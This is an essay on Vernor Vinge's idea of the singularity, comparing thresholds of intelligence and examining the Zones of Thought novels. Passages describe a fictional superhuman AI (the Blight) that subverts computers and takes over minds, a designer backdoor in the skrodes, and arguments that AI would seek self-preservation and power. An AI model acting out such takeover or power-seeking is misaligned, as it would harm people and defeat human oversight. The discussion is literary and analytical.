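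Hanson's point about the brain is the more damaging. If people with the same brains went from stone tools to steam engines, something other than faster simulation was at work. Damien Sullivan suggested an explanation in the same exchange. In his "crude model", a brain thinks up scenarios, evaluates them and remembers them. People moved much of the remembering onto paper and later some of the evaluating onto computers, which left them freer to think of new ideas. He called the next step obvious, presumably meaning that machines would think up the scenarios as well. He expected exponential growth and saw no reason for an explosion.

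### Other ways to draw the line

The philosopher Daniel Dennett arranged minds in a similar order in *Kinds of Minds* (1996). Darwinian creatures have fixed behaviour, and selection removes those whose behaviour fails. Skinnerian creatures, named after the psychologist B. F. Skinner, try out actions and repeat the ones that bring a reward. Popperian creatures test actions in an internal model, which, as the philosopher Karl Popper put it, lets their hypotheses die in their stead. Gregorian creatures, named after the psychologist Richard Gregory, also use tools from their culture, above all words, to come up with better ideas and test them better.

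Vinge's comparison goes straight from Darwinian to Popperian creatures, skipping learning by trial and error. A pigeon that learns in an afternoon to peck a key for grain has adapted far faster than natural selection could manage, possibly without simulating anything. Dennett also counted mammals, birds and fish as Popperian to some degree. If he was right, foresight alone doesn't explain why humans progressed so much faster than other animals, and the tools of culture explain more of the difference. This fits Hanson's evidence well, because tools can accumulate for thousands of years while brains stay the same.

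The British biologist Julian Huxley was more interested in awareness. In his 1957 essay "Transhumanism", he wrote that the universe was becoming conscious of itself through human beings. He compared humanity to someone suddenly appointed "managing director of the biggest business of all, the business of evolution", without having asked for the job or prepared for it. In *The Phenomenon of Man* (1955), the French Jesuit and palaeontologist Pierre Teilhard de Chardin borrowed Huxley's description of man as evolution "become conscious of itself". Teilhard believed that evolution was leading to a final union of minds, which he called the Omega Point. Huxley wrote an admiring introduction to the English translation but did not share Teilhard's religious conclusion.

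Knowing about evolution is far from understanding oneself. A person can know that natural selection made her brain without knowing what would happen if a surgeon changed one of its circuits. Huxley's unprepared director is closer to Vinge's researchers with their parameters, since both can direct the process before they understand it.

The Polish novelist Stanisław Lem went further and proposed giving up on understanding, at least for a while. In *Summa Technologiae* (1964), he worried that scientific information would outgrow the supply of scientists, so he suggested "breeding" it. Theories would vary and compete in an artificial medium, much as organisms do, and those that best predicted the world would survive. People could then use the theories without having to understand how they arose. Lem also expected humans to rebuild their own bodies, and he ended the book with a mock indictment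 of evolution as a short-sighted designer that can never scrap a design and start again.

Lem's information farm would be very fast but would have no foresight at any step. Vinge assumed that machines would speed up the human way of testing ideas. They could equally speed up natural selection, and if variants are easy enough to produce, a machine that does this might be easier to build than the kind Vinge assumed.

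Eliezer Yudkowsky placed the dividing line at self-redesign. He regards natural selection and intelligence as two kinds of optimisation, processes that hit small targets in a large space of possibilities. One can measure a result in bits by counting how many times the space must be halved to leave only possibilities at least as good as that result. If only one possibility in a million is that good, the result measures about 20 bits.

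In blog posts from 2008, Yudkowsky distinguished what an optimiser produces from the machinery that does the optimising. Natural selection produced wings and eyes, but a better eye does not make selection more efficient. A few of its products, such as sex, did change how selection works. Human brains produced science and writing, which improved the methods of discovery but left the brain much as it was. An AI that rewrote its own code would improve the optimiser itself, and the improved optimiser would do the next rewrite.

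John Clark had made a similar point in the 1998 exchange. Culture is "Lamarckian", after the naturalist Jean-Baptiste Lamarck, who believed that creatures pass on traits acquired during their lives. People can teach their children algebra but cannot pass on a brain that years of algebra have changed. For an AI, Clark said, that distinction would disappear. Hanson agreed that this should speed up change, all else being equal, but asked by how much, and whether all else was equal. Yudkowsky's account is open to the same question. Progress sped up a great deal while the brain's design stayed fixed, so that design cannot have been the only limit. Removing it would leave the other limits in place.

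The physicist Max Tegmark draws nearly the same line in *Life 3.0* (2017). Life 1.0, such as a bacterium, gets both its hardware and its software from evolution. Life 2.0 designs much of its software, as a person does by learning a language or a trade. Life 3.0 can design its hardware too. Tegmark admits the boundaries are fuzzy. He suggests that mice, which can learn, might count as 1.1, and people with artificial knees and pacemakers as 2.1.

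Max Tegmark's distinction between hardware and software fits computers better than brains. When a person learns French, the connections between her brain cells physically change, so learning alters her hardware too. Life 3.0 also doesn't have to be clever, since a robot with little intelligence would qualify if it could rebuild every part of itself.

### Whether thought is blind too

The American psychologist Donald Campbell argued that thought is a form of trial and error carried out inside the head. In *Blind Variation and Selective Retention in Creative Thought as in Other Knowledge Processes* (1960), he wrote that every real gain in knowledge, including those made by thinking, needs a source of variations, a consistent way of selecting among them and a way of preserving the ones selected. As evidence, he cited the mathematician Henri Poincaré's account of lying awake while ideas rose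 in crowds and collided until pairs of them locked together.

Campbell called variations blind if the right one is no more likely to come up than a wrong one, and if a failure does nothing to correct the next attempt. Blind variations need not be random. A radar beam that sweeps the sky in a fixed pattern is blind in his sense because it is no more likely to point at an aircraft than anywhere else.

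People rarely seem to think by blind trial and error. A plumber looking for a leak, for example, starts with the joints. Campbell replied that such shortcuts are knowledge that somebody first gained through blind trials, and that there are no shortcuts for going beyond what anyone already knows.

The philosopher Paul Thagard rejected the parallel in "Against Evolutionary Epistemology" (1980). He argued that scientists form hypotheses to explain particular puzzling facts, so their guesses are much more likely to be useful than chance variations. A mutation has no such connection with what the organism needs. Dean Simonton, a psychologist who spent decades developing Campbell's theory, came to treat blindness as a matter of degree. In Simonton's account, an idea is sighted to the extent that the thinker produced it because she already knew it would work. This version is easier to believe than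 Campbell's original but claims less, since it allows that much ordinary thinking is sighted and that mainly the most original thinking is blind.

*Why an Intelligence Explosion might be a Low-Priority Global Risk* applies a related argument to genius, claiming that even Einstein was lucky to be born when earlier discoveries had made his own possible. But a search can depend on earlier discoveries without being blind. Charles Darwin and Alfred Russel Wallace hit on natural selection independently, twenty years apart, and both credited Thomas Malthus's essay on population. Two people choosing blindly from every possible idea would hardly have chosen the same one, but their shared reading had narrowed the search.

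Vinge's comparison holds even if Campbell was completely right, because it concerns where failures happen. A pilot who tries a bad idea in a simulator loses a few minutes, but the same idea could kill her in the air. Campbell's argument is a stronger objection to the hope that a sufficiently intelligent mind could reach new knowledge by thought alone. Every model is accurate only because of earlier contact with the world, and running it faster doesn't make it accurate in new situations. A superhuman mind might need far fewer experiments than people do, but if it altered itself in a way no mind had tried before, it would probably have to find out by trial whether the change was an improvement.

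### Six hard cases

The four thresholds give different answers for familiar examples:

| Case | Foresight | Self-redesign | Self-understanding | Exceeds humans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bacteria | No | No | No | No |
| Selective breeding | Yes, in the breeder | No, the breeder changes another species | No | No |
| Human science | Yes | Of its methods and tools, hardly of the brain | Partial | As a community, on many tasks |
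| Gene editing of humans | Yes | Possible, but not yet for intelligence | Very little | No |
| A business firm | Yes | Yes, of its organisation | Partial | On some tasks |
| A neural network trained by gradient descent | None in training, though the finished network may have some | No, the training program changes it | Little or none | Varies with the network and the task |

Selective breeding falls between natural selection and design. A breeder who wants a faster horse uses foresight to choose the parents, but she still depends on blind variation that arises by chance. People turned wolves into greyhounds this way without knowing that genes existed.

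Scientists have repeatedly redesigned their methods, for example by adding controlled experiments and statistics, but they understand much less about how their own minds work. In 1986, biologists published a nearly complete wiring diagram of the nervous system of the roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans*, which has 302 nerve cells, compared with about 86 billion in a human brain. Decades later, researchers were still working out how that wiring produces the worm's behaviour.

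Gene editing could let people redesign the brain. *The Biointelligence Explosion* (Pearce, 2012) predicts that humans will edit their own genomes and bootstrap their way to superintelligence. Its epigraph quotes the biologist Edward O. Wilson, who wrote in 1999 that our species "is about to decommission natural selection". In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genomes he had edited when they were embryos, to make them resistant to HIV. He had picked a single gene that biologists already knew played a role in HIV infection.

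Intelligence is a harder target. Aysu Okbay and colleagues (2022) compared the genomes of about three million people and found nearly 4,000 variants associated with how long a person stays in education, each with a tiny effect. Nobody knows what most of these variants do in the brain, or whether they cause the difference at all. Editing hundreds of them might work, but people would be redesigning their own minds based on correlations, with very little understanding of how those minds work.

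Business corporations are the hardest case for Vinge. In the same 1996 essay, he described them as a second gentle model of evolution, alongside the bacteria. Corporations compete mainly through knowledge, and when one fails, its knowledge often survives in others. They can also grow, merge and split, much as he expected superhuman minds to do.

Sullivan took up this comparison in 1998 when he argued that the singularity had already happened. He pointed out that the American economy had turned itself into a vast war machine in the 1940s, dismantled it, and a generation later assembled another huge structure to send a few people to the Moon. No single mind could have done either. He called the singularity "a product of language, money, writing, and law", which allow people to form large, lasting and self-modifying firms. Vinge had heard a similar claim at an artificial intelligence conference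 in 1982, when an audience member told him that the version of the singularity in which humanity and its machines form a single organism had happened centuries ago.

Sullivan has a good case by the four thresholds. A firm plans ahead, and when it reorganises its research department, it changes the part of itself that produces its ideas. Its accounts and organisation chart amount to a crude model of the firm, though managers often can't predict what a reorganisation will do. A firm can also outdo any of its members, as his example of the Boeing 747 suggests.

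A firm still differs from the mind Vinge imagined, because every idea in a firm has to fit inside some human head before anyone can pass it on, and it has to travel by speech or writing. A firm may therefore produce many more ideas than a person without producing any that a person could not follow. On this reading, firms come close to weak superhumanity, because they achieve through numbers what a faster mind would achieve through speed, but they do not show that strong superhumanity is possible.

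A neural network is hard to place for a different reason, which is that its training falls somewhere between mutation and engineering. Gradient descent isn't blind in Campbell's sense, because each error determines the correction that follows. But it has no foresight either, because the gradient only describes how the error changes close to the current weights.

How a mind was produced may also affect what it wants. *The Selfish Machine* discusses Anthony Zador and Yann LeCun's (2019) argument that there is no reason for AI systems to develop human-like drives for dominance, because natural selection did not make these systems. Critics call this false reassurance, and some reply that a system with almost any goal would have reasons to preserve itself and gain power, however it came into being.

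A trained network can have abilities that the training process lacks. DeepMind's 2017 program AlphaZero learned to evaluate chess positions by gradient descent, from games against itself. During a game, it used those evaluations to explore lines of play before choosing a move, which is foresight in the full sense. But it did not help design itself. A network takes part in redesign only when its engineers use it to help build its successor.

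## The boundary in A Fire Upon the Deep

*A Fire Upon the Deep* is set in a version of the Milky Way where physics limits intelligence, and the limit rises with distance from the galaxy's centre. Vinge called the resulting regions the Zones of Thought. A civilisation can become superhuman if it moves far enough outwards, while a crew that travels far enough inwards loses the ability to think.

| Zone | Living minds | Machines | Travel |
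|---|---|---|---|
| Unthinking Depths, around the galactic core | Too dim to run a ship | Break down before the crew does | Slower than light |
| Slow Zone, which contains Earth | Human level | Useful, but never truly intelligent | Slower than light |
| Beyond | Human level, with more help from machines further out | Real AI, more capable further out | Faster than light |
| Transcend | Powers, which are superhuman | No limit that anyone below knows of | Faster than light |

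Conditions also change gradually within a Zone. At the bottom of the Beyond a starship covers only one light-year a day. The headbands that link brains to computers work poorly in the Middle Beyond, but visitors from the High Beyond keep wearing them because they dislike giving them up.

Pham Nuwen, a trader from the Slow Zone, gives the novel's best account of the Depths. His captain believed that advanced civilisations must lie towards the crowded core, and led twenty ships that way. After a thousand years and 250 light-years, the ships began to fall silent one by one. The survivors blamed faulty components rather than the region they were entering. Pham guesses that by the end his crew had an IQ of about 60, and he remembers fooling with the life support.

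### A date turned into a place

Vinge's essays place the singularity at a particular time, beyond which nobody can see, but in the novel it is the border of the Transcend, and people live on both sides of it at once. *Zones of Thought*, on the fan wiki Tropedia, describes the Singularity in this setting as "spread out sideways". A civilisation in the Beyond can cross over by moving outwards while its neighbours stay behind and keep trading. In 1998 Vinge called the Zones a "playing field" where he could try out different possibilities for superhuman minds.

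The critic John Clute (2020) traces the idea to Poul Anderson's novel *Brain Wave* (1954), in which the Solar System drifts out of a region that has always hampered electrical and chemical processes, including those of the brain. Anderson's change is an event that affects everyone on Earth at about the same time, while Vinge made it a difference between regions of the galaxy. Clute thinks none of Vinge's contemporaries built a galaxy so well suited to telling stories. In an essay for Reactor, the novelist Jo Walton pointed out that either the Beyond or the Slow Zone could supply plenty of stories by itself.

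The Zones also keep the Powers from deciding everything. A character quoted in *Two Vernor Vinge Book Reviews* (2024) compares the lower Zones to "a deep of ocean", where creatures are fairly safe because those on the surface can't easily reach them. Goods still move down, and some devices that only nearly sentient factories can make keep working at lower levels, so people in the Middle Beyond use antigravity fabric they could not manufacture.

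Even with this protection, Vinge had trouble putting people and Powers into the same plot. In *Behind the Scenes of A Fire Upon the Deep*, he says the chapters on a medieval planet went smoothly from the start, but those about Ravna Bergsndot, a human librarian caught up in the Powers' affairs, were "enormously difficult", and he threw out a long draft. Pham helped solve the problem. A Power called Old One rebuilds him from a wreck to serve as its agent, which gave Vinge "a direct witness" to the Slow Zone, the Depths and the nature of the Powers. Pham carries part of Old One in his head, and the reader learns about the Power mostly through him.

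### Growth up to a ceiling

Vinge gave no formula for the Zones. A simple model, which is not his, fits them fairly well: self-improvement runs until it meets the local ceiling. If I is the intelligence of a machine that can improve itself, and C(r) is the highest intelligence that physics allows at a distance r from the galactic centre, then

dI/dt = kI²(1 − I/C(r))

Far below the ceiling, the bracket is close to 1 and the machine follows the runaway curve dx/dt = kx². Near the ceiling, the bracket shrinks to zero and growth stops. This is Gregory Benford's "resistive term", whose strength depends on where the machine is.

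Without a ceiling, a machine that starts at I = 1 and k = 1 would reach infinite intelligence at time 1. With a ceiling of 2, it takes about 1.54 units of time to come within 10 per cent of the limit. With a ceiling of 1,000 it takes 1.01 units, and with a ceiling of a million almost exactly 1. Growth feeds on itself so strongly that the much higher ceilings take no longer to reach. A mind's location, which sets its ceiling, then matters much more than its age, so a border in space can serve the same purpose as a date.

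The model also covers journeys inwards. If a ship carries its computers to a place where C(r) is lower than I, the bracket turns negative and their intelligence falls. This happens to the *Out of Band II*, which takes Ravna and Pham to the bottom of the Beyond. Most of its automation stops working when the Slow Zone engulfs it.

Living brains lose much less than machines do as they move down through the Zones, so they would need a separate ceiling. A high ceiling also doesn't force anyone to reach it. Ravna's employer, Vrinimi Organization, has run a communications station in the Middle Beyond for fifty thousand years without becoming a Power.

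Competition still pulls civilisations outwards, much as Vinge argued in 1993. One trader in the novel explains that the side with the better computers wins almost any economic or military contest, so races keep migrating towards the top in the hope of building utopias. Some become Powers, and many meet disaster. An observer in the Beyond therefore sees mainly civilisations that have not yet tried to move up, which may make staying put look more stable than it is.

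### The awakening at the High Lab

The prologue is set just inside the Transcend, where a human civilisation called Straumli Realm has found an archive that had been lost to every network for perhaps five billion years. The members of its expedition, whom Vinge (1992) calls "archaeologist programmers", hope to learn a secret or two that will make their people rich.

In the draft that Vinge threw out, Straumli Realm released the thing in the archive in desperation, to avoid losing a war. That would have illustrated his argument from competition. In the published version, Straumli Realm releases it out of curiosity and a desire for money.

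The Straumers follow recipes from the archive to build a local network that is faster than any at home, then add and modify nodes using further recipes. After about a year, the network has become superhuman "almost without the humans realizing", and the Straumers' own computers have become mere front ends to it. They have almost no understanding of how the mind they created works.

The Straumli researchers took precautions. Pham later asks why they didn't stop when the results departed from the records. The trader Blueshell replies that caution is enough in the lower parts of the Beyond, however sophisticated the threat. But people can test a recipe for the Transcend only in the Transcend, where it becomes sentient if it runs on the devices it describes, so the first full test may itself cause the accident.

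Vinge conveys the acceleration by shrinking the unit of time. Early on, months pass in a sentence. When the new mind is a few days old, each hour feels longer to it than all the time before, and soon each second does. Taken literally, this means its total experience doubles every hour and later every second. If the doubling time halved with every doubling, its growth would reach a singularity at a definite moment. Vinge then fits "more change than ten thousand years of a human civilization" into about ten seconds, some thirty billion times the human pace.

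The physical world does not speed up along with the newborn mind. The mind wastes thousands of microseconds searching the humans' oldest network, whose signals travel only at the speed of light. When the humans flee in a frigate and a freighter, its only weapon is a communications laser too weak to melt steel. It uses the laser to slip its agents into the frigate's computers through a sensor. On the frigate's primitive hardware, the agents are less intelligent than a person, and they can't halt a mechanical process that has already started, so the frigate explodes. Afterwards the newborn has to wait minutes and hours, an "enormous stretch of time" by its standards, while it builds ships and transmitters.

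The newborn also knows itself less well than it thought. It had overlooked a data container that the humans loaded onto the frigate a hundred hours earlier. When it asks how this could happen, it now knows what to look for and finds blind spots that somebody "carefully installed from the beginning". This mind has foresight, exceeds every human and has just rebuilt itself, yet it failed to understand itself exactly where an enemy had tampered with it. Even after the inspection, it wrongly believes that the frigate's destruction has removed the only threat, when the real danger is getting away aboard the freighter.

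This episode is weaker evidence for rapid self-redesign than it first appears, because the newborn is recovering powers it held five billion years before, and the archive contains the instructions. A mind can follow a finished plan very quickly even if the plan took ages to work out, and Vinge doesn't describe how the first such mind came to exist.

Vinge had not wanted to write from inside a superhuman mind. "I really don't want to have a Blight PoV", he noted in the manuscript, using the novel's later name for the newborn, and added, "too bad!" He got round the difficulty by warning that the newborn feels "things more, and less, than a human might feel" and then listing human emotions such as horror and relief as the nearest equivalents.

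### Powers and the Blight

Most Powers lose touch with the Beyond within about ten years. Nobody there knows whether they die, lose interest or turn into something else, although scholars of "Applied Theology" study the question. At the newborn's pace of roughly a thousand human years per second, ten years would contain about 300 billion years of change. In 1993 Vinge guessed that a merely fast mind would burn out within weeks, and the silence of the Powers may extend that idea to a larger scale.

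According to a review in Strange Horizons, a Perversion is a Power that turns back towards the rest of the galaxy with malign intent. Perversions are rare in the novel, because nearly all Powers have better things to do than exterminate lesser creatures. Vinge was partly hopeful about real machines too. The Long Now Foundation (2007) reports his view that superhuman intelligences would be wise enough to keep people around as a backup. When asked, he said the machines would spend "about four hours" clever enough to exterminate humanity but not yet wise enough to spare it.

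The Blight is a Perversion that extends its own mind by using other people's. Soon after the disaster at the High Lab, Blueshell visits Straumli Realm, over a hundred light-years away in the Beyond, and notices that certain officials seem to be under someone else's control. The Blight later takes over whole populations and their archives. In terms of the model, it can't bring its full intelligence to a place with a lower ceiling, but it can control brains that already work there. In his essay, Vinge welcomed networks of people and machines as one route to superhuman intelligence. The Blight's victims are part of such a network but have no say in its decisions.

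Pham defeats the Blight by activating Countermeasure, which came out of the same archive and is aboard the freighter. He does this at the bottom of the Beyond, using knowledge that the dying Old One put into his brain. Countermeasure pushes the Slow Zone outwards by thousands of light-years. In the model, this lowers C(r) around the Blight without changing its design, so the Blight can no longer run and no human or alien has to outthink it. The expansion also stops the machines that thousands of harmless civilisations need to survive, and trillions of people die.

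Countermeasure succeeds because Vinge's galaxy limits how intelligent a mind can be, and that limit can be moved. Its builders were at least as capable as the Blight, and Pham needs a Power's help to use it. People without such allies would have to impose their own limit, for instance by restricting the computers that a mind like the Blight needs, before the mind could interfere.

### Packs and riders

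The freighter lands on a planet whose inhabitants, the Tines, redesign their own minds without advanced technology. A Tine is a pack of about three to eight dog-like animals that think together by exchanging sounds. None of the animals is intelligent alone. Each pack is a separate person, so SF Encyclopedia describes the species as "more gestalt than Hive Mind".

When a member dies, the pack can take in another, and its personality changes. A wandering pack named Wickwrackrum loses its member Rum, adopts a survivor from an enemy pack and becomes Wickwrackscar. A pack can also plan changes in its membership. Woodcarver, an artist and ruler, has preserved her character for centuries by breeding replacements from her own members, and the inbreeding is now making her senile.

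Her rival Flenser breaks packs apart and recombines the pieces to produce useful minds. His creation Steel uses the same method to assemble eight puppies, hoping to make a genius. The puppies become a gentle, brilliant mathematician who grows devoted to a human boy Steel is deceiving. Steel knows enough about minds to breed for talent but not to predict what the resulting mind will care about.

The Tines make self-redesign look ordinary. They breed themselves selectively, with foresight and a partial understanding of the results, and remain about as intelligent as people. Their biology helps keep them at that level, because a pack with many more than eight members loses coherence. Radio lets the members of one pack think together across long distances. In *After Singularity, Chop Wood, Carry Water* (2011), a Publishers Weekly interview about the sequel *The Children of the Sky*, Vinge said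 he expected electronic communication to complicate their lives further.

The Skroderiders, Blueshell's species, have the opposite difficulty. They look like small trees and have good long-term memories, but naturally form almost no short-term ones. About five billion years ago, someone gave their ancestors skrodes, wheeled carts that let them move and remember what they were just doing. Blueshell often falls silent mid-conversation while he consults his skrode.

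No Skroderider understands how a skrode works. They discover very late that its designers left a backdoor in it, which the Blight can use to take over any rider. Pham stops trusting his two Skroderider companions, although neither has done anything wrong, and Blueshell later dies rescuing a child. Unlike the newborn at the High Lab, the Skroderiders can't search themselves for tampering, because they have never understood the part they would need to search.

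### The Slow Zone as a picture of failure

*A Finite Future* (2011) describes AI, faster-than-light travel and real nanotechnology as "just flat out impossible" in the Slow Zone. In 1998 Vinge said he used his stories about this Zone to explore what happens if nobody ever creates superhuman intelligence. In them, "lots of neat things happen", but all technical progress levels off within a few hundred years, and people look back on the late twentieth century as the "era of failed dreams".

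He wrote most fully about that future in *A Deepness in the Sky* (1999). The publisher's page *Read Two Chapters From Vernor Vinge’s A Deepness in the Sky* (2023) places the novel thirty thousand years before *A Fire Upon the Deep*. Humans have spread to many planets, travelling slower than light. Their civilisations rise, collapse and start again, while a fleet of traders called the Qeng Ho carries knowledge between them.

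The Qeng Ho rarely write new software. They have accumulated programs for thousands of years, and their "programmer archaeologists" search the layers for something that nearly does the job. At the bottom of their timekeeping system, a small program still counts seconds from the zero point of an early computer operating system. That point came about fifteen million seconds after a human first stepped onto the Moon, though most Qeng Ho believe the count began with that step. Vinge's *Talk for USENIX'05, April 2005* (2005) places the novel thousands of years after hardware and software reach equilibrium, when programmers can only dig up old code or reinvent it.

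Since machines can't become more intelligent, another society in the novel, the Emergents, alters people instead. They infect people with a virus called mindrot and adjust it to release chemicals in chosen parts of the brain, which leaves the victim obsessed with a single speciality. The Emergents call this condition Focus. A Focused person can translate, program or analyse data brilliantly for days, but has little freedom left. Focus is a cruel form of intelligence amplification that fits Vinge's 1993 warning about elites, and it substitutes for the AI that nobody could build. Pham, who also appears in this novel, is tempted to use Focus to found an empire that would never collapse, until he faces what it does to its victims.

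None of these people knows about the Zones. They have tried for thousands of years to build a thinking machine and have concluded that it can't be done, which is true where they are. SF Encyclopedia notes the irony that the story takes place close to the edge of the Beyond, where the book's alien inventor might have flourished. At the end, Pham and his companions set off to look for higher technology in the wrong direction, towards the core.

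The Slow Zone is therefore ambiguous as a picture of our own future. In the story, a law of nature prevents people from building thinking machines. When Vinge discussed the same failure as a real possibility, he blamed people's inability to organise large software, the worry behind his Murphy's Counterpoint. People living through such a failure might never find out which explanation was right, although building one thinking machine would show that no law forbids it.

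Vinge (2007) gives the human explanation its fullest treatment in *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*, the notes for his talk at the Long Now Foundation. He describes an "Age of Failed Dreams" in which large software projects fail more and more spectacularly, until even unlimited money can't disguise the result. A bug in a fully automatic air traffic system, for example, might bring a dozen aircraft to the same point at once. Customers stop asking for faster hardware that they can't use, so manufacturers slow their plans, and Moore's Law ends even though no physical barrier is in sight. Research on new materials then stagnates. Data storage keeps improving the longest, which leaves people with enormous databases and no software that can properly exploit them. Vinge imagines ageing nerds in old people's homes in 2040, asking where the Singularity is.

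Vinge then imagined three long futures without a singularity. In the first, the great powers return to the nuclear standoff of the Cold War and may destroy civilisation in a single afternoon. The second is a golden age of peace and high living standards, much like Gunther Stent's. The third, the "Wheel of Time", is a cycle of disasters and recoveries. Vinge thought the cycle much more plausible than the golden age and cited *A Deepness in the Sky* as an example. He recommended self-sufficient settlements away from Earth, partly because settlements with separate histories could compare their experience by radio, much as the Qeng Ho do with ships.

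He still thought the singularity was more likely than any of this, according to a note on the same page. The talk is useful mainly because it lists signs of failure that an observer could check. One of the clearest is a decline in demand for advanced hardware.

### "Automation" and language models

While drafting *A Fire Upon the Deep*, Vinge wanted a word for computer systems that readers would not confuse with star systems. He chose "automation" because it was very general. In the novels, the word covers everything from a door lock to a machine more intelligent than a person, so readers can easily find a resemblance to any particular technology.

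*Two Vernor Vinge Book Reviews* likens programmer archaeology to prompt engineering, the craft of wording a request so that a large language model, the kind of system behind current chatbots, produces what the user needs. In both cases the answer may already be in the system, and the skill is in extracting it. The comparison is limited because an archaeologist can read an old program line by line, but nobody can read a language model's weights that way.

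At least one reader who returned to the trilogy in 2026 thought the Focused were even closer to language models. They do much of the work that people now give to these models and share some of their faults, including confident invention. The same reader recognised the young refugees in *The Children of the Sky*, who grew up near the top of the Beyond with machines that helped them think. They are now stuck in the Slow Zone with a ship's computer that feels like a pocket calculator. They regard writing algorithms by hand as work for small children, and some of them rebel to get their machines back. Another reader objected that Vinge's AIs seemed much more like independent agents than chatbots, which is certainly true of the Powers.

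The refugees are the better comparison because their trouble depends on how people come to rely on a tool, which Vinge could observe without knowing how the tool would work. The Focused resemble language models for a reason Vinge did not intend. For the story, he assumed that no machine in the Slow Zone could do such flexible work, so he had the Emergents use altered human brains. Engineers later trained machines on enormous quantities of human writing to do some of that work.

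None of these parallels can show whether real intelligence has a ceiling, because Vinge set the ceilings to suit his plots. But the novels can illustrate the four thresholds separately, as they do with the Tines and the Blight.

Some of the setting's limits on technology are specific enough to check against real events. *Two Vernor Vinge Book Reviews* argues that real technology has already crossed several of the lines between the Slow Zone and the Beyond, such as real-time translation. The Focused translators had a harder task, since they began with an unknown alien language. But if our part of the galaxy does have a ceiling, it is higher than Vinge set it, because ordinary computers have already passed that level.

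## Whether lesser minds can understand greater ones

Vinge made two versions of the claim that people could not understand a world of superhuman minds. In the strong version, people could understand a superhuman mind no better than a goldfish understands a person. A goldfish can learn that a shadow over the tank means food, but no explanation could teach it what a mortgage is. In the mild version, people could still understand some of what happened, but progress would be harder to follow than ever before.

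In one of the 1998 mailing-list posts by Finney and colleagues, Vinge wrote that the change would very likely be as great as the difference between a chimpanzee and a human, and added the goldfish comparison only in a parenthesis with a smiley. The two comparisons support quite different claims. A chimpanzee in a zoo understands a little about the people who run the zoo. It knows which keeper brings the food and may know which one carries the keys, though it can't follow the budget meeting that will decide where it lives next year.

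The word "unknowable" is also ambiguous, since it can mean unpredictable or unimaginable. Damien Sullivan pointed out in *Re: The Singularity* (1998), a message to the Extropians' mailing list, that people in 1798 couldn't predict 1898. Yet an educated person of 1798 could have followed an explanation of the telegraph. Sullivan thought Vinge was worried that people might be unable even to imagine the possibilities, which would be worse than predicting wrongly. Science fiction writers get the future wrong all the time, he wrote, and are in trouble only "when they can't project". He didn't believe superhuman minds would put them in that position.

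### Language and abstraction

Robin Hanson objected that the goldfish comparison assumes a single scale of intelligence, on which any mind far above a creature's own must baffle it. He thought goldfish fail to understand people because they seem incapable of abstract thought. A person with language can state a claim about atoms, inflation or somebody else's mistaken belief and reason about it, although evolution didn't prepare her for any of these subjects. Theories of language, logic and computation sharply distinguish general systems like this from more restricted ones. Hanson thought this was the distinction that mattered, and that humans already had this general ability.

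Hanson allowed that the most successful new minds might require new ideas about minds, but he saw little reason to think that nobody could explain those ideas to humans. He pointed out that researchers had learned a great deal about quantum computers after only a few years of serious attention. He also noted that groups of people understand things that none of their members could master alone.

In July 1998, before the symposium, Hanson considered in *Incomprehensible Minds* what the strong version would mean for psychology, neuroscience and AI. These sciences already have concepts that let people imagine "a zoo of possible minds", each with its own advantages. If the strong version were true, the important minds would be ones that nobody can now conceive of, and they would appear before engineers had built much of this zoo. Hanson found that hard to believe, but admitted he had been "seduced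 by the apparent generality" of human language and computation.

A defender of the goldfish comparison could reply that language was only one threshold and that there may be another above it. A fish doesn't know that it lacks grammar, and people might be equally unaware of what they lack. This can't be ruled out, but the same argument would apply to a superhuman mind, and to any mind above that, so it gives no particular reason to expect a threshold just beyond human intelligence.

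Hanson's argument also has a weakness. He thought that even quite stupid computer programs could understand almost anything that people explained to them in enough detail, and mentioned Cyc, a large database of common-sense facts that can draw logical conclusions. A program like this can record that Romeo loves Juliet and infer that somebody loves Juliet, without grasping much about love. If that counts as general understanding, people could have it and still miss most of what mattered about a superhuman mind.

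### Insects and useful predictions

Hal Finney accepted a comparison of humans to insects, rather than goldfish, but argued that it did not show that superhuman minds would be unknowable. Insects probably have no understanding in the human sense, so it is not surprising that they don't understand people. He therefore asked whether insects can predict people as well as they predict the rest of their world.

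Lesser minds can often understand greater ones. A butterfly's instincts amount to a simple model in which large moving animals are dangerous, and the model works because some people do try to catch butterflies. Fleas, lice and cockroaches have lived off humans for thousands of years without knowing what a human is. Finney concluded that people might likewise form simple, correct ideas about superhuman minds whose mental life was far beyond them.

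A butterfly probably doesn't distinguish between a person and a cow. Similarly, Vinge wrote in his reply to the physicist Michael Nielsen, who had compared humans with bacteria, that people might not recognise a superhuman creation as an intelligence and might take it for "just another force of nature". They could then study it as they study the weather, and perhaps forecast it about as well.

Insects' predictions can also fail disastrously. In the 1870s, swarms of the Rocky Mountain locust covered large parts of the American West. The last recorded live specimens date from 1902. Settlers had probably destroyed the species by ploughing and flooding the river valleys where it laid its eggs. They were mostly growing crops, and few knew the effect on the locusts. The locusts' instincts had worked for a very long time, but did not prepare them for agriculture. The survival of fleas and cockroaches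 is therefore weak comfort, since humans have wiped out other insects.

### Values, competition and preparation

Nick Bostrom thought people could predict much more than Finney's insects can. If several superhuman agents competed, economic reasoning should explain some of their behaviour, although he suspected there might be only one. He also expected superhuman minds to spread through space in a growing sphere, at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. More room and material would help with a wide range of goals, so this prediction doesn't depend on knowing exactly what such a mind wants.

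Astronomers have seen no sign of a sphere like this. Vinge had suggested that advanced civilisations might be too strange for people to interact with. By 1998, he thought that intelligence leading to self-destruction explained the silence better than the singularity did. No observation supports Bostrom's most specific prediction, but the silence doesn't refute him, since superhuman minds may never have arisen close enough for us to see them.

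Bostrom's main argument was that people will create the first superhuman minds, or become them, and so should be able to influence what those minds want, and that a mind with enough power will reshape the world to suit its values. He called this the "track hypothesis" because each possible set of values would send the future down a different track towards its own end state. Forecasting that end state would require knowing what the most influential people valued when they built the first superhuman mind.

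Bostrom conceded that somebody could know a greater mind's goal and still know little about the world it would produce. Suppose its only goal were to create as much pleasure as possible. It might be very hard to work out what arrangement of matter would do this, or what living there would feel like. He also assumed that the builders would give the mind the values they intended, unless they made a serious mistake. The researchers in Vinge's scenario, who were only tweaking some parameters, might make such a mistake without noticing.

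His argument about preparation requires less. If nobody could know anything about the world after the singularity, nobody could have a reason to think that any present action would make that world better. For any outcome x, total ignorance would leave people with no grounds for denying that

P(x, if we prepare) = P(x, if we do not prepare).

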